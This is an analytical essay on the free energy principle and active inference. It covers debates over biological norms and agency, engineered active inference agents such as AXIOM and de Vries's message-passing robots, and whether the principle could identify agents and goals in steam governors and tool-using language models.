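A defender could reply that the laws governing the driver's molecules never change, and that a large enough model would treat every new habit as a change of state. That is probably true, but such a model would describe the person's molecules and not their goals. Chollat-Namy and Montévil (2025) argue in *What Drives the Brain?* that disorganisation allows a living system to reorganise in a way nobody could have specified in advance. If they are right, no one could write down the useful large-scale variables beforehand.

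Kiverstein and colleagues reply that free energy models may be able to describe metastable systems, which keep forming and dissolving patterns of coordination without settling into any. Such a system can be shaped by its past and still return, on average, to familiar regions. They acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody had built such models.

### Failing by one's own standard

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama describe the mark of intentional behaviour as that it can succeed or fail, and can go better or worse. Nothing a stone does can be judged in this way. They add that such norms are hard to fit into science, because science deals in facts. The free energy principle seems to offer a way to fit them in. If an organism's usual states are its preferred ones, then surprisal measures how far it has fallen short of them.

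Suppose someone has had untreated diabetes for years, with blood glucose averaging 10 millimoles per litre and a standard deviation of 1.5, and a drug brings it down to 6. Judged by the patient's own history, the new reading is 3.6 nats more surprising than the old average, so the treatment looks like a failure. It looks like a success if we use the distribution for healthy people, with an average of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 1, because the old reading of 10 was about 10 nats more surprising than the healthy average. Whether the treatment counts as a success therefore depends on which distribution we use, and the patient's body doesn't determine that.

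Addiction raises the same problem. If a smoker has gone without cigarettes on only 1% of days, a day without smoking has a surprisal of 4.6 nats, compared with 0.01 nats for a day with smoking. Giving up is therefore a deviation from the smoker's norm, as measured by their past behavior. If they give up for good, the record slowly changes until smoking becomes surprising. By this standard, a system can depart from its norm only temporarily, because any departure that lasts long enough becomes the new norm.

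The philosopher Jakob Hohwy argues that the free energy principle can supply real norms. He is interested in self-supervision, which is how a system could correct its own perception and learning without a teacher. He takes the principle to be an analysis of what it is for a self-organising system to exist. On this view, the standard for correction comes from the system's own existence rather than from a designer or observer, because a system that fails to keep its free energy low will cease to be the system it is.

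It works better for perception than for the patient and the smoker. Someone who mistakes a wolf for a dog has made an error that the next few seconds may correct, and a model that makes fewer such errors is better by a standard the person already uses. But the diabetic patient has survived for years, so their glucose level isn't a failure by the standard of continued existence alone. The disease may well shorten their life, but that counts against their present state only if we average over decades. Over one month, their condition is steady. Hohwy could say that the relevant model is that of a healthy human being. The patient would then clearly fail, but by a standard drawn from other people.

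A better defence would use Van de Cruys and colleagues' reply to the dark room problem, which is that evolution has built some expectations into the body that experience can't easily revise. The smoker's brain may expect nicotine while the rest of the body still "expects" clean lungs. One part of the system would then fail by the standard of another, which is close to how many smokers describe their situation. As with the dark room, those expectations would have to be measured independently of what the person usually does. The norm would then come from the body's corrective responses and their effects on survival, and the probability would only reflect it.

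Enactivists locate the norm in viability. Autopoiesis alone can't supply it, because a system is either autopoietic or not, and a sick animal is as autopoietic as a healthy one. Di Paolo therefore adds adaptivity, a system's capacity to distinguish tendencies that carry it towards the limit of its viability from those that carry it away, and to act on the difference before reaching the limit. The self-producing catalyst shows how adaptivity differs from avoiding surprise. If disturbances are small, amounts of 1.7 and 2.3 are about equally surprising, but 1.7 is nearer to the threshold of 0.5, below which the catalyst disappears. An adaptive system would treat the two amounts differently. The catalyst isn't adaptive, because it can't detect its limit.

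Judged by viability, the diabetic patient is doing badly, which is the right result. But viability also implies that Pacific salmon fail when they swim upstream to breed and then die, which seems odd. Enactivists allow for norms beyond survival by arguing that habits can sustain themselves much as metabolism does, and so can create their own norms. Smoking is such a habit, so this account seems to supply a norm in favour of the next cigarette, which is the same problem the free energy account had. Enactivists can reply that the habit damages the body it depends on, so the smoker's norms conflict, but they still need to explain why the body's norm should take priority.

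### The problem of meaning

Kiverstein and colleagues connect norms with what they call the problem of meaning in artificial intelligence. An agent in an open-ended situation has to work out which of its knowledge is relevant. A robot making tea might need to consider whether the kettle is full. It can usually ignore the wallpaper, but not if the wallpaper is peeling into the gas flame. Almost anything could matter, and the agent would take too long to search through everything it knows. An internal model that listed every context in advance would avoid the search, but nobody knows how to write one.

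They argue that organisms avoid the problem because they have needs. A hungry animal's needs and history shape what it perceives, so it doesn't have to perceive neutral objects first and then calculate which are relevant. In their view, artificial agents lack this because they aren't the source of their own values, needs and goals.

This argument conflates a claim about performance with a claim about ownership. The claim about performance has weakened since 2022, because language models often pick out what is relevant in requests that nobody anticipated, despite having no metabolism. The claim about ownership doesn't depend on how well a system performs. A model might identify the one dangerous clause in a contract even though nothing in the contract is good or bad for the model. Kiverstein and his co-authors could accept that the model can find the clause and still insist that it has no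 stake in the contract. But they would then need another reason to think that a model's lack of needs limits what engineers can build.

Their proposed remedy follows two design principles from Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke: an artificial agent should maintain itself under precarious conditions, and it should regulate its interactions to stay viable. Since it is difficult to build a robot that produces its own body, the remedy relies instead on "sensorimotor autonomy", in which the robot would develop patterns of behaviour that sustain themselves and one another. These patterns would give it something to maintain.

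Kiverstein and colleagues argue that the free energy principle can't explain meaning. It describes statistical dependence, and a correlation between one thing's states and another's doesn't make the second thing's states meaningful to the first. They look to enactivism to explain meaning, which they think comes from a system's history, structure and needs. They want mathematics from the principle, because enactivists have described autonomy and adaptivity mostly in words. They conclude that each framework needs the other.

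Combining the two theories seems to benefit the enactivists more than Friston. They would gain equations and could choose different ones if those proved unsuitable. The free energy principle would need an outside theory to determine which of the many systems it covers have a point of view, which its most ambitious supporters hoped to derive from the principle itself. The simulated bacterium shows how lowering expected free energy differs from self-maintenance. Its movements may lower expected free energy, but if it never finds food, it decays only if the programmer has added a rule that makes it do so. Even then, the computer keeps running the program after the simulated bacterium has decayed.

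### Starting from organisation

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) keep Markov blankets and active inference as modelling tools but base agency on organisation. They object that pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all be describable as probabilistic steady states. Such a description doesn't show which of them produce their own boundaries and constraints, so they first ask what produces what, then apply the statistical tools.

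López-Díaz and Gershenson start from semantic closure, an idea from the physicist Howard Pattee. In a cell, genes specify proteins, and some of those proteins belong to the machinery that reads genes, so the genes, as symbols, help build their own interpreter. López-Díaz and Gershenson represent this with what the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr calls an (F, A)-system, where F stands for fabrication and A for assembly. Roughly, the cell fabricates a protein as a chain, which then assembles into a working part that may help with further fabrication.

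Diagrams of this kind usually leave out time, which is what the paper adds. Constraints act, decay and regenerate at different speeds. An enzyme might complete a reaction in milliseconds and last for hours, so it counts as a fixed structure for the reaction and as a perishable product for the cell. The circle of production is consequently never complete at any single moment. It exists only because each part is replaced before its absence stops the others. López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that a closed organization unfolding in this way already has a primitive form of anticipation, and they distinguish four conditions:

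- autonomy, in which a system regenerates its own constraints while exchanging matter with its surroundings
- goal-directedness, in which its activity is biased towards keeping it viable
- agency, in which it anticipates possible futures and adjusts its dealings with its environment accordingly
- open-endedness, in which it reconstructs the variables, the means of action and the norms that define its future viability

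Deleting relations from the full diagram gives weaker organisations. These form a partial order, in which one organisation ranks above another only if it contains all the other's relations, so some pairs have no ranking. The order is not presented as an evolutionary sequence. On this account, a system may be autonomous or goal-directed without being an agent, which allows for simple chemical systems that maintain themselves but anticipate nothing.

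The statistical model is a network of variables that update at different times and whose joint distribution depends on the system's context, material and past interactions. Someone who has already identified the organisation can calculate Markov blankets in this network and use active inference to model the system's behaviour. This reverses Friston's order of explanation. It also deals with the difficulty that a row of five temperatures has many equally good blankets, because the blanket worth studying would be one that the system helps to produce.

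López-Díaz and Gershenson call their theory falsifiable. They accept that a diagram is only a hypothesis about what each part does, which experiments have to confirm. For example, a biologist could stop a cell from replacing one enzyme and check whether the predicted structures decay in the predicted order. This test is more demanding than finding a steady state, and a stone or a thermostat would fail it.

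Deciding which of a system's dependencies count as part of its organisation and which count as supplies remains a problem, however. Closure can't require a system to produce everything it depends on, since humans can't make vitamin C and many parasites can't make much of what they need. In Nave's example of an electricity grid, whether the system replaces its own parts depends on what we include. The control centre alone can't mend its wires, but if we include the repair crews, the factories that make cable and the farms that feed the workers, all of which use electricity, then the larger system does replace its own parts.

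## Building artificial agents by active inference

Engineers who use active inference write a program that chooses its actions by minimising expected free energy, and they call the program an agent, rather than waiting for one to emerge from a physical system. Biehl and colleagues point out that the errors they found in Friston's derivations don't affect this work, because the engineers assume an agent from the start.

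### From four tables to an action

The standard program works with a short list of possible states and moves in discrete steps. Its designer fills in four tables:

- likelihoods, the probability of each observation in each hidden state
- transitions, the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action
- preferences, the probability that the agent assigns in advance to each observation, which does the job of a goal
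- initial beliefs, the probability of each state at the start

The program then repeats a loop. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) sets out the steps from belief to action.

1. The program updates its belief about the hidden state by minimising variational free energy. In a small enough problem this gives the exact Bayesian posterior.
2. It lists the possible plans, each a sequence of actions, and predicts what each would lead to.
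3. It scores each plan by its expected free energy G, the expected cost minus the expected information gain.
4. It gives each plan a probability proportional to exp(−G), adds up the probabilities of all the plans that begin with the same action, and takes the action with the largest total.

Many versions also learn by counting. Suppose an agent doesn't know whether a signpost is reliable, and starts with one imaginary correct sign and one imaginary incorrect sign. After it sees eight correct signs, the counts are nine and one, so its estimated probability of a correct sign has risen from 0.5 to 0.9.

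Suppose that a prize lies on the left or on the right, with equal probability. The agent can "look", which shows it a cue that reveals the side, or "stay", which shows it nothing. The designer assigns a preferred probability of 0.3 to seeing nothing and 0.2 to each of the two cues. The remaining 0.3 goes to outcomes that neither action can produce, such as holding the prize.

Looking carries a penalty of −ln 0.2 = 1.609 nats whichever cue appears, but it also shows the agent which of two equally likely answers is correct, a gain of 0.693 nats of information. Staying carries a penalty of −ln 0.3 = 1.204 nats and gives the agent no information. The table gives the scores for these preferences and for a version in which "nothing" has a probability of 0.6 and each cue 0.1.

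| Preferences | Action | Expected cost | Information gain | G (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing 0.3, each cue 0.2 | look | 1.609 | 0.693 | 0.916 |
| nothing 0.3, each cue 0.2 | stay | 1.204 | 0 | 1.204 |
| nothing 0.6, each cue 0.1 | look | 2.303 | 0.693 | 1.609 |
| nothing 0.6, each cue 0.1 | stay | 0.511 | 0 | 0.511 |

The agent looks when its preferences are set to 0.3 and 0.2, and stays when they are set to 0.6 and 0.1. Its likelihoods, transitions and initial beliefs are the same in both cases, so only the preferences differ. The designer specifies the agent's goal by writing these preferences in a table.

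The designer also decides how curious the agent is by setting how strongly it prefers some observations to others. The theory fixes the exchange rate, with one nat of information gain offsetting a loss of one nat in log preference. The agent therefore looks whenever "nothing" is less than twice as probable, in its preferences, as each cue. The ratio is 1.5 in the version that looks and 6 in the version that stays. If the score left out information gain, both versions would stay.

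### Preferences and rewards

In reinforcement learning, the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. Reward is a number that the designer attaches to states or actions. Da Costa and colleagues turn rewards R(s) into preferences with the formula

C(s) ∝ exp( β R(s) )

where β is a positive number that sets how strongly the agent is drawn to rewarding states. Applied to observations, the formula covers both versions of the example. If seeing nothing earns a reward of 1 and seeing a cue earns 0, the ratio of the preferences is exp(β). A β of 0.405 gives the ratio of 1.5, and a β of 1.792 gives the ratio of 6. The curious agent and the incurious one could therefore have identical rewards.

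de Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, argues that preferences spare the engineer a separate job of designing rewards. He calls it "notoriously difficult" to write a reward function that gives the right behaviour in every condition a robot may meet. But the formula also works backwards: anyone who has written the preferences can take their logarithm and has written a reward function. De Vries himself assumes that the practitioner specifies the preferences. If the designer of a cleaning robot forgets to mention the vase, it is no safer for having been left out of a probability distribution.

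Active inference differs from ordinary reward maximisation in two ways, one of which is how it values information. A reward-maximising planner for a partially observable Markov decision process, a problem in which the agent gets only clues to the true state, will also look before it chooses a side. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and looking reduces the reward by 0.1. Guessing earns 0.5 on average, while looking and then choosing correctly earns 0.9. The planner looks because the cue improves its later choice, and it would not look if it had no later choice to make. The active inference agent with preferences of 0.3 and 0.2 would look even then.

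Valuing information for its own sake is wasteful if nothing will depend on it. It can also be a sensible shortcut, because working out the later use of every fact takes a lot of calculation, and a learner often can't tell in advance which facts will matter. De Vries acknowledges that Bayesian and intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning already represent uncertainty and reward exploration. He claims only that they tend to add these as extra components, whereas active inference combines them in a single score.

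The other difference is that expected free energy compares whole distributions. Da Costa and colleagues point out that without its ambiguity term, it becomes KL control, an engineering method in which the agent makes its predicted distribution of states match a preferred one.

An agent that tries to match a preferred distribution can behave oddly. Suppose the designer of a delivery robot gives "parcel intact" a preferred probability of 0.97 and "parcel broken" 0.03. A smooth road never breaks parcels, and a bumpy one breaks 3% of them. The divergence from the preferred distribution is −ln 0.97 = 0.030 nats for the smooth road and zero for the bumpy one, so a robot using KL control takes the bumpy road. A robot using active inference does the same if it can see the state of the parcel, because finding out whether the parcel broke counts as information. An agent that minimised only the expected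 negative log of the preferred probability would take the smooth road, which scores 0.030 nats against 0.135 for the bumpy one. The designer of a distribution-matching agent therefore has to treat the preferred probabilities as target frequencies, because choosing them as strengths of desire can lead the robot to break parcels.

### Planning more than one step ahead

Da Costa and colleagues ask when an active inference agent gets as much reward as possible. They use Bellman optimality as the standard. A rule for choosing actions is Bellman optimal if no other rule has a higher expected reward from any state at any time. They assume that the agent already knows the transition probabilities and the rewards, and they let β grow without limit, which concentrates all the preferred probability on the states with the highest reward.

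Under these conditions, the standard loop is optimal when the agent plans one step ahead. It can fail for longer plans because it scores fixed sequences of actions. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors and then presses a red or a green button. Behind door A, a lamp lights up red or green at random, and the button of the same colour always wins. Behind door B, either button wins 70% of the time. The plan "A, then red" wins half the time, and so does "A, then green", so the standard loop picks door B. But an agent that went through door A would see the lamp before pressing a button and could win every time.

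A later version, sophisticated inference, starts from the last decision. It works out the best button for each colour of the lamp, then uses those answers to score the doors, and picks A. Da Costa and colleagues prove that this recursive version is Bellman optimal over any finite number of steps. In the limit it coincides with backward induction. If several actions earn the same reward, the agent takes the one that leaves its future states most varied, which Da Costa and colleagues describe as keeping its options open. They say the results carry over to partly observed problems.

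These theorems show that an active inference agent need not be worse than a reward maximiser, but not that it is better. As β grows, costs outweigh any fixed amount of information, so the trade-off that made the agent look in the first example disappears, and information matters only for breaking ties. The proof that the agent is optimal relies on its then behaving like a conventional planner.

Longer plans also take a lot of computation, since four possible actions over ten steps give more than a million sequences to score. Da Costa and colleagues mention several ways to reduce this, such as abandoning a plan once its running score is much worse than the best one found, searching only part of the tree, or training a neural network to propose plans. Reinforcement learning researchers use much the same methods.

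### An agent that learns simple video games

Most active inference agents have been small, with a model hand-built for one task. *AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent meant to remove this limitation by learning its model from the pixels of a game. The agent consists of four mixture models, which are statistical models that sort data into clusters.

- One groups the pixels into objects, each with a position, a colour and a shape.
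- Another sorts the objects into types by colour and shape, so that what the agent learns about one ball applies to the next.
- A third builds up a library of simple motions, such as falling, sliding and bouncing, which all the objects share.
- The last predicts which motion an object will switch to and whether the player will score, using the action, the object's type and its distance from the nearest other object.

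When an observation fits no existing cluster well enough, AXIOM starts a new one. Every 500 frames it tries merging clusters in its model of interactions, and keeps the mergers that improve its predictions of motions and rewards, as measured by free energy. After a ball has hit the bottom of the screen at a few different spots and lost a point each time, merging can produce a general expectation that a ball hitting the bottom loses a point. To choose an action, AXIOM simulates between 64 and 512 possible futures and scores them by expected reward and by how much it would learn about interactions. Its preferences come from the game's points, so here too the goal is set by whoever wrote the scoring rules.

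Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on ten games they designed, in which the objects are plain coloured shapes. They ran each agent ten times on each game, with 10,000 steps per run. They compared AXIOM with two strong deep reinforcement learning systems: BBF, which learns the value of actions without a model of the game, and DreamerV3, which learns a model with neural networks. The table gives the average total reward for each agent, including a version of AXIOM without the information gain term.

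| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −96 | −55 |

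AXIOM has a higher average score than both rivals in six games, by a wide margin in Gold and Hunt, and ties with the better rival in Aviate and Jump. Heins and colleagues write that AXIOM matches or beats both systems in every game, but in their own results it scores lower than both in Cross and Drive.

The version without information gain does even better, beating both rivals in nine games out of ten and the full AXIOM in eight, though some of those differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Heins and colleagues explain that curiosity leads the agent into situations that are informative but lose points. That explanation is reasonable, and curiosity might help over a longer run. They also designed the games so that learning them wouldn't depend on difficult exploration. Still, information gain is what most clearly separates active inference from ordinary planning with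 a learned model, and on this benchmark it mostly lowered scores.

The object-based model seems to account for most of the agent's success. When Heins and colleagues switched off the merging of clusters, the average reward fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt. They acknowledge that they built in the assumptions about objects by hand. Those assumptions suit games made of single-coloured shapes, and Heins and colleagues leave the harder cases of Atari games and Minecraft for future work. The two neural systems start with no such knowledge, but Heins and colleagues confirmed that with more practice these systems improve at the games in which they had seemed to learn nothing.

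AXIOM is also much smaller, with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters against 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Updating its model takes 18 milliseconds a step, compared with 135 for BBF. But AXIOM also spends 252 to 534 milliseconds a step planning, which BBF doesn't do, so BBF is faster overall. DreamerV3 is slower than both, at about a second a step.

Heins and colleagues also changed the objects' appearance halfway through the game Explode. New shapes made little difference to AXIOM's performance, but new colours reduced it slightly because AXIOM treated the recoloured objects as new types and had to relearn their behaviour. The researchers could prevent this by making AXIOM identify objects by shape alone. This is easy in a model whose parts have a plain meaning and would be much harder in a large neural network.

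AXIOM's developers produced all of these results on their own benchmark. The code and games are public, so other groups can repeat the comparison and, more usefully, add games that the developers didn't choose.

### Robots and message passing

In a March 2026 paper, De Vries, an electrical engineer in Eindhoven, tries to persuade other engineers that active inference suits machines with deadlines, failing sensors and limited batteries. A robot playing football, for example, can't always spend half a second planning a pass. He thinks a team of toddlers would probably beat the robots that won the humanoid football final at RoboCup 2025, an international robot competition. He partly blames the usual design, in which perception, planning, control and learning are separate modules with different algorithms, and the connections between them tend to break.

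His alternative is one probabilistic model and one kind of calculation, called message passing. The engineer writes the model as a factor graph, a diagram in which each node stands for a factor, a function that relates a few variables, and each line stands for a variable. A node combines the messages that arrive on its lines, sums over the variables it no longer needs, and sends the result to its neighbours. In de Vries's example, seven variables have ten possible values each, which makes ten million combinations. No factor involves more than three of the variables. The three largest have a thousand entries each, so message passing needs a few thousand operations to find the probabilities of one variable. (De Vries says a few hundred, which is too low, but the saving is still huge.)

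In the "reactive" form he recommends, a node recalculates only when one of its incoming messages changes. If a camera fails, the nodes connected to other sensors keep working. If the battery runs low, the nodes exchange fewer messages and the beliefs become rougher, and if the robot has to act at once, it uses the beliefs it has. A player that can't see the ball would move to get a better view before deciding what to do, because its score counts the information it would gain. De Vries's group and its collaborators have built an open-source toolbox, RxInfer, that performs this kind of inference for models an engineer specifies.

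The argument is plausible, but much of it supports message passing rather than active inference. Engineers can use message passing with any model that factorises, including in a robot that maximises an ordinary reward. Being able to stop early is also a limited advantage, because the answer the robot has by then may be poor. If the graph contains loops, the messages may not converge. De Vries accepts that performance depends on the structure of the graph, the order of the updates and the approximations used.

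He presents no benchmark comparisons and describes the engineering case as "largely unvalidated". According to him, most of the advantages have appeared only in small experiments, RxInfer isn't yet production-quality software, and few engineers have the mix of skills the approach requires. One useful comparison would be between a message-passing robot and a modular one with the same battery and deadlines. Another would be between two robots with the same model and message passing, only one of which counts information in its score. AXIOM's results suggest that the outcome of the second comparison can't be assumed.

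De Vries also hopes that engineers will eventually specify only broad preferences, such as the desired condition of a room for a cleaning robot, and leave the rest of the model to learning. But he describes the preference model as having parameters that come from experience, so ordinary learning could change the preferences too. Suppose a cleaning robot starts with counts of eight for clean rooms and two for dirty ones, and adds one to the matching count after each room it visits. After 90 dirty rooms, its preferred probability of a clean room has fallen from 0.8 to 0.08, and it has no reason to clean. Someone has to keep the preferences separate from ordinary learning, or at least decide which experiences may change them.

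### Agents with needs

One way to make preferences less arbitrary is to tie them to a body. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to meet three separate needs to stay "alive" in a simple virtual world. The paper is mainly about whether such an agent could have feelings, but one can examine the design of its needs without settling that.

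Separate simulators hold the true state of the agent's body and of its surroundings. At each step they give the agent a limited set of observations, and it responds with an action. The agent therefore has to infer the state of its own body as well as its surroundings. It has a pre-programmed preference distribution over bodily states. At any moment it focuses on the need it judges most pressing given what its surroundings offer, and handles its other needs by routine. Solms and colleagues compare this to a lecturer who notices a full bladder only when the lecture ends.

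They insist on keeping the needs separate, because an animal in a burning building might escape the heat but suffocate if it only lowered its total need. Suppose that each need runs from 0 to 10 and that anything above 7 is fatal. One action removes all the overheating but leaves suffocation at 8, and another brings both down to 5. The totals are 8 and 10, so an agent that minimised the total would choose the first action and die.

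The example rules out a simple sum but not a single score. If preferences follow a bell curve around zero need, surprisal grows with the square of the distance, and the comparison becomes 64 against 50, which favours the safe action. Solms and colleagues acknowledge that their agent must also end up with one number, its expected free energy. A reinforcement learner with a suitably curved reward would make the same choice. Their design adds attention to one need at a time, and they could measure whether that helps an agent survive.

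Because the agent gets only limited observations of its body, it can be wrong about its needs. Solms and colleagues predict that it would keep returning to a place where cues once meant that a need would be met, even after the place had stopped meeting it. It would give up only when the need had grown strong enough to outweigh the cues. They compare this to an animal that returns to a place where it received cocaine. They don't report a test of the prediction. The heated room has the same weakness, because a match held to its sensor has the same effect as a fire in the grate.

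Solms and colleagues say that their agent has "endogenous goals" and that a wrong inference moves it towards oblivion. The obvious objection is that they wrote the goals themselves. They discuss a similar objection, that a pre-programmed mechanism is no sign of feeling, and reply that evolution programmed people too. This seems right as a point about origins. A person's thirst is no less their own because natural selection produced it, so a need can't belong to somebody else merely because they programmed it.

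A better test is to ask what would happen if the preferences changed. If a programmer edited the table so that the agent preferred an empty energy store, it would drain the store as skillfully as it had kept itself running. People's preferences can also change, as when someone with severe anorexia avoids food, but their bodies still need it. A need in this sense is whatever a system must have to keep going, whether or not the system prefers it.

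Solms and colleagues reproduce part of this distinction by keeping the body in a separate simulator. Their agent can prefer something that is bad for its simulated body, which makes no sense if a system's preferences are just a record of what usually happens to it. But they also wrote the rules by which that body declines, and as with the simulated bacterium, the program would keep running whatever happened to the body.

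Solms and colleagues cite Anil Seth, who allows that robots with real requirements for energy and structural integrity could have a non-biological form of homeostasis. A designer can choose whether such a robot prefers a full battery, but it needs charge to run whatever it prefers. If the battery runs flat, the robot stops, but it can start again when somebody plugs it in, just as the electricity grid's control centre can resume work after a blackout. The robot is therefore less precarious than a starving animal, whatever preferences its designer gives it.

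## Finding agents and goals in other AI systems

An agent built with active inference has its goals written into a table of preferences, where an engineer can look them up. A language model has no such table, but the free energy principle might still let an observer work out whether the model is an agent and what it is trying to do, if the principle applies to everything that persists and has a boundary. How much that would tell us depends on what else passes the same test, and an eighteenth-century machine passes it easily.

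### The steam engine's governor

James Watt's centrifugal governor holds a steam engine near a steady speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle that carries two heavy balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, and a linkage closes the steam valve. When the engine slows, the balls drop and the valve opens. The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor famous in the 1990s as an example of control without representation, since no part of it measures the speed and then calculates a valve setting.

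Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, derive the same machine's behaviour from active inference. They give the governor a generative model with two lines:

ψ = x + z

x′ = −α(x − ψ₀) + w

Here ψ is the angle of the arms, x is the hidden state behind it, ψ₀ is the resting angle, and z and w are noise. The number α sets how fast the hidden state should return to ψ₀. Baltieri and his co-authors write down the free energy of this model and let both "perception" and "action" descend its slope. If α is very large, the estimate of x goes straight to ψ₀ whatever the balls are doing, so only the equation for action is left:

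da/dt = −c (ψ − ψ₀)

They then set c to sin ψ₀ × k/I, where k relates the height of the balls to the engine's torque and I is the flywheel's moment of inertia. This gives the textbook equation for the engine's speed near equilibrium.

Baltieri and colleagues make clear that they chose the constants to produce the match, so we learn nothing new about governors from it. They conclude that the generative model belongs to the observer. Looking for it inside the machine would be a category mistake, since α and the noise terms express the observer's assumptions. They worry that virtually any system can be described this way, and add that one could just as well treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment.

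The governor even fits Friston's description of a strange particle. It is large enough that noise matters little, and if we ignore friction in the linkage, its valve affects the balls only by changing the speed of the spindle.

The governor's "goal", its resting angle ψ₀, depends on the load G that the engine is driving, through cos ψ₀ = G/k. If a mill adds looms and the load rises from 0.5k to 0.72k, the resting angle falls from 60 to 44 degrees and the engine runs about 17% slower. To the mill's owner, who wanted a steady speed, this is a fault in the governor. In the active inference description, the preferred angle has changed and the governor still reaches it.

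*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) tries to limit the problem by distinguishing between being a model and having one. To an outside observer, the governor *is* a model of its environment, whereas a brain that carries out inference *has* a model. Scientists may say that a system has a model if this leads to testable predictions they would not otherwise have made. By that standard the governor doesn't have one, because ordinary mechanics predicts everything it does. The standard is good, but it relies on comparing predictions, and the free energy description applies whether or not a system meets it.

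Writers on agency still disagree about how much a boundary contributes. López-Díaz and Gershenson start from organisation, whereas *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) attributes a rudimentary "self" to an organism because of its Markov blanket and the continuous activity that preserves its goals. The activity matters more than the blanket here, but we can identify it only if we already know the organism's goals.

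### A language model with tools

Suppose a programmer asks a language model to fix a bug in some software. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, called the context. A control program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again to get the next one. When the model writes a command, the control program runs it and adds the result to the context. This lets the model read files, edit them, run the tests and try again, sometimes for hours. Many systems also keep notes in files because the context has a limited length.

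To apply Friston and colleagues' criterion, we first have to sort the variables. The programmer and the software are external, the commands are active, and the results that come back are sensory. The internal variables are harder to identify.

The weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed while the model works, so they are constants, like the length of the governor's arms, rather than states. The context changes with every token, so it is the natural candidate for the internal states, but it also contains the commands and their results. We could count only the newest command as active, only the newest result as sensory, and all the earlier text as internal, which works but is a bookkeeping convention.

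The notes raise a different problem, because whether they are part of the system depends on who has permission to edit them. Under sparse coupling, external states can act on internal ones only through the senses. The notes can count as internal, like a memory, if only the model's own commands can change them, but not if the programmer can also edit them, because an edit would change an internal state without going through the senses.

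Companies also run many copies of the same model at once. We could draw a boundary around each run, around a group of runs that share files, or around all of them together. Suppose we know that a company has installed one of two versions, with equal probability, and that one version answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. Each copy then has a 50% chance of answering "yes". But if one copy answers "yes", the chance that a second will too rises to 82%, even though no message has passed between them. The copies become independent only when we fix the weights as well as the text that goes into and out of each copy. With the weights fixed, each run can count as a separate thing, but so can the whole group, so this doesn't tell us whether a thousand copies are one agent or a thousand.

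The actions of Friston's agents must also affect their internal states only through their senses. Commands meet this condition, since the effects of an edit reach the model through the result it reads. But every token the model writes also goes directly into the context. The system is an ordinary particle if we label the context as internal and a strange one if we label it as a sense, although the wiring is the same in both cases, as with the car's cruise control.

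Strange particles must also be free of noise, but the control program picks tokens at random. A developer can switch this off by having the program always take the most probable token. Changing one setting could therefore make the system qualify as an agent, with little change in how well it fixes software. However, computers usually generate "random" numbers with a deterministic formula. If we count the state of that formula as internal, the system was already free of noise before the setting changed.

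The mathematics is also a poor match, because the path-based theory describes quantities that vary smoothly, whereas tokens come one at a time. A physicist could apply the theory to the voltages in the computer's chips, but the natural boundaries would then fall between pieces of hardware, such as chips and cables, rather than between conversations.

Even if we settle all this, we still need a probability distribution to define the system's preferences. Friston's lemma uses the probability of the system's own sensory paths. Suppose 70% of the model's test runs in deployment report a failure. A failure then has a surprisal of 0.36 nats and a success 1.20, so the model "prefers" the less surprising outcome, a failed test. As with the security lamp, these figures describe what the system happens to encounter, in this case its workload.

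A better candidate might be the model's own predictions. Nobody can read a cell's generative model directly, but a language model computes an explicit probability for any text, including the output of a test it is about to run. An experimenter could compare these probabilities with the outcomes the model works towards. If it assigns failure a probability of 0.7 and then keeps editing until the tests pass, its predictions differ from its goals.

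The programmer's request predicts the model's behaviour much better than either distribution does. If the request changes, the model will pursue something else with the same weights. But we can read the request without any theory of boundaries, and we can't tell from it whether the model is also pursuing something nobody asked for, which is what worries people.

### Passive predictors and open loops

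In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argued that a language model's outputs are the active states of a Markov blanket. The outputs affect the world because they end up on web pages, people carry out the plans in them, other software takes them as input, and readers pick up ideas from them. The paper was responding to the objection that language models only predict text and so aren't agents, which was common in 2023, when most people knew the models as chatbots. Roman Leventov also argued with Byrnes about whether the free energy principle is useful.

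Kulveit and colleagues called language models atypical active inference agents, with a gap between action and perception, because the models lacked a quick way to perceive what their outputs had done. Developers trained a new version only about once a year, and the effects of the old version's text mostly didn't feed back into that training.

Kulveit and his co-authors were partly answering the cognitive scientist Giovanni Pezzulo and his colleagues, who also compared active inference with generative AI. In Kulveit's summary, Pezzulo's group argued that living things acquire their models by acting with a purpose and predicting the results, which grounds their knowledge in experience and gives them a sense that things matter. Kulveit's group expected most of the difference to disappear once the loop between action and observation tightened.

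For a model with tools, the loop between acting and observing now takes seconds. The model runs a test, reads the failure and tries something else, so the argument from passivity no longer applies to these systems. Pezzulo's argument still partly applies, because the weights usually stay fixed during a run, which keeps most of the model's learning separate from its acting. But developers also train models on tasks in which the models act, and that is closer to learning from experience. Faster feedback doesn't solve the problem of meaning, which is whether anything matters to the model.

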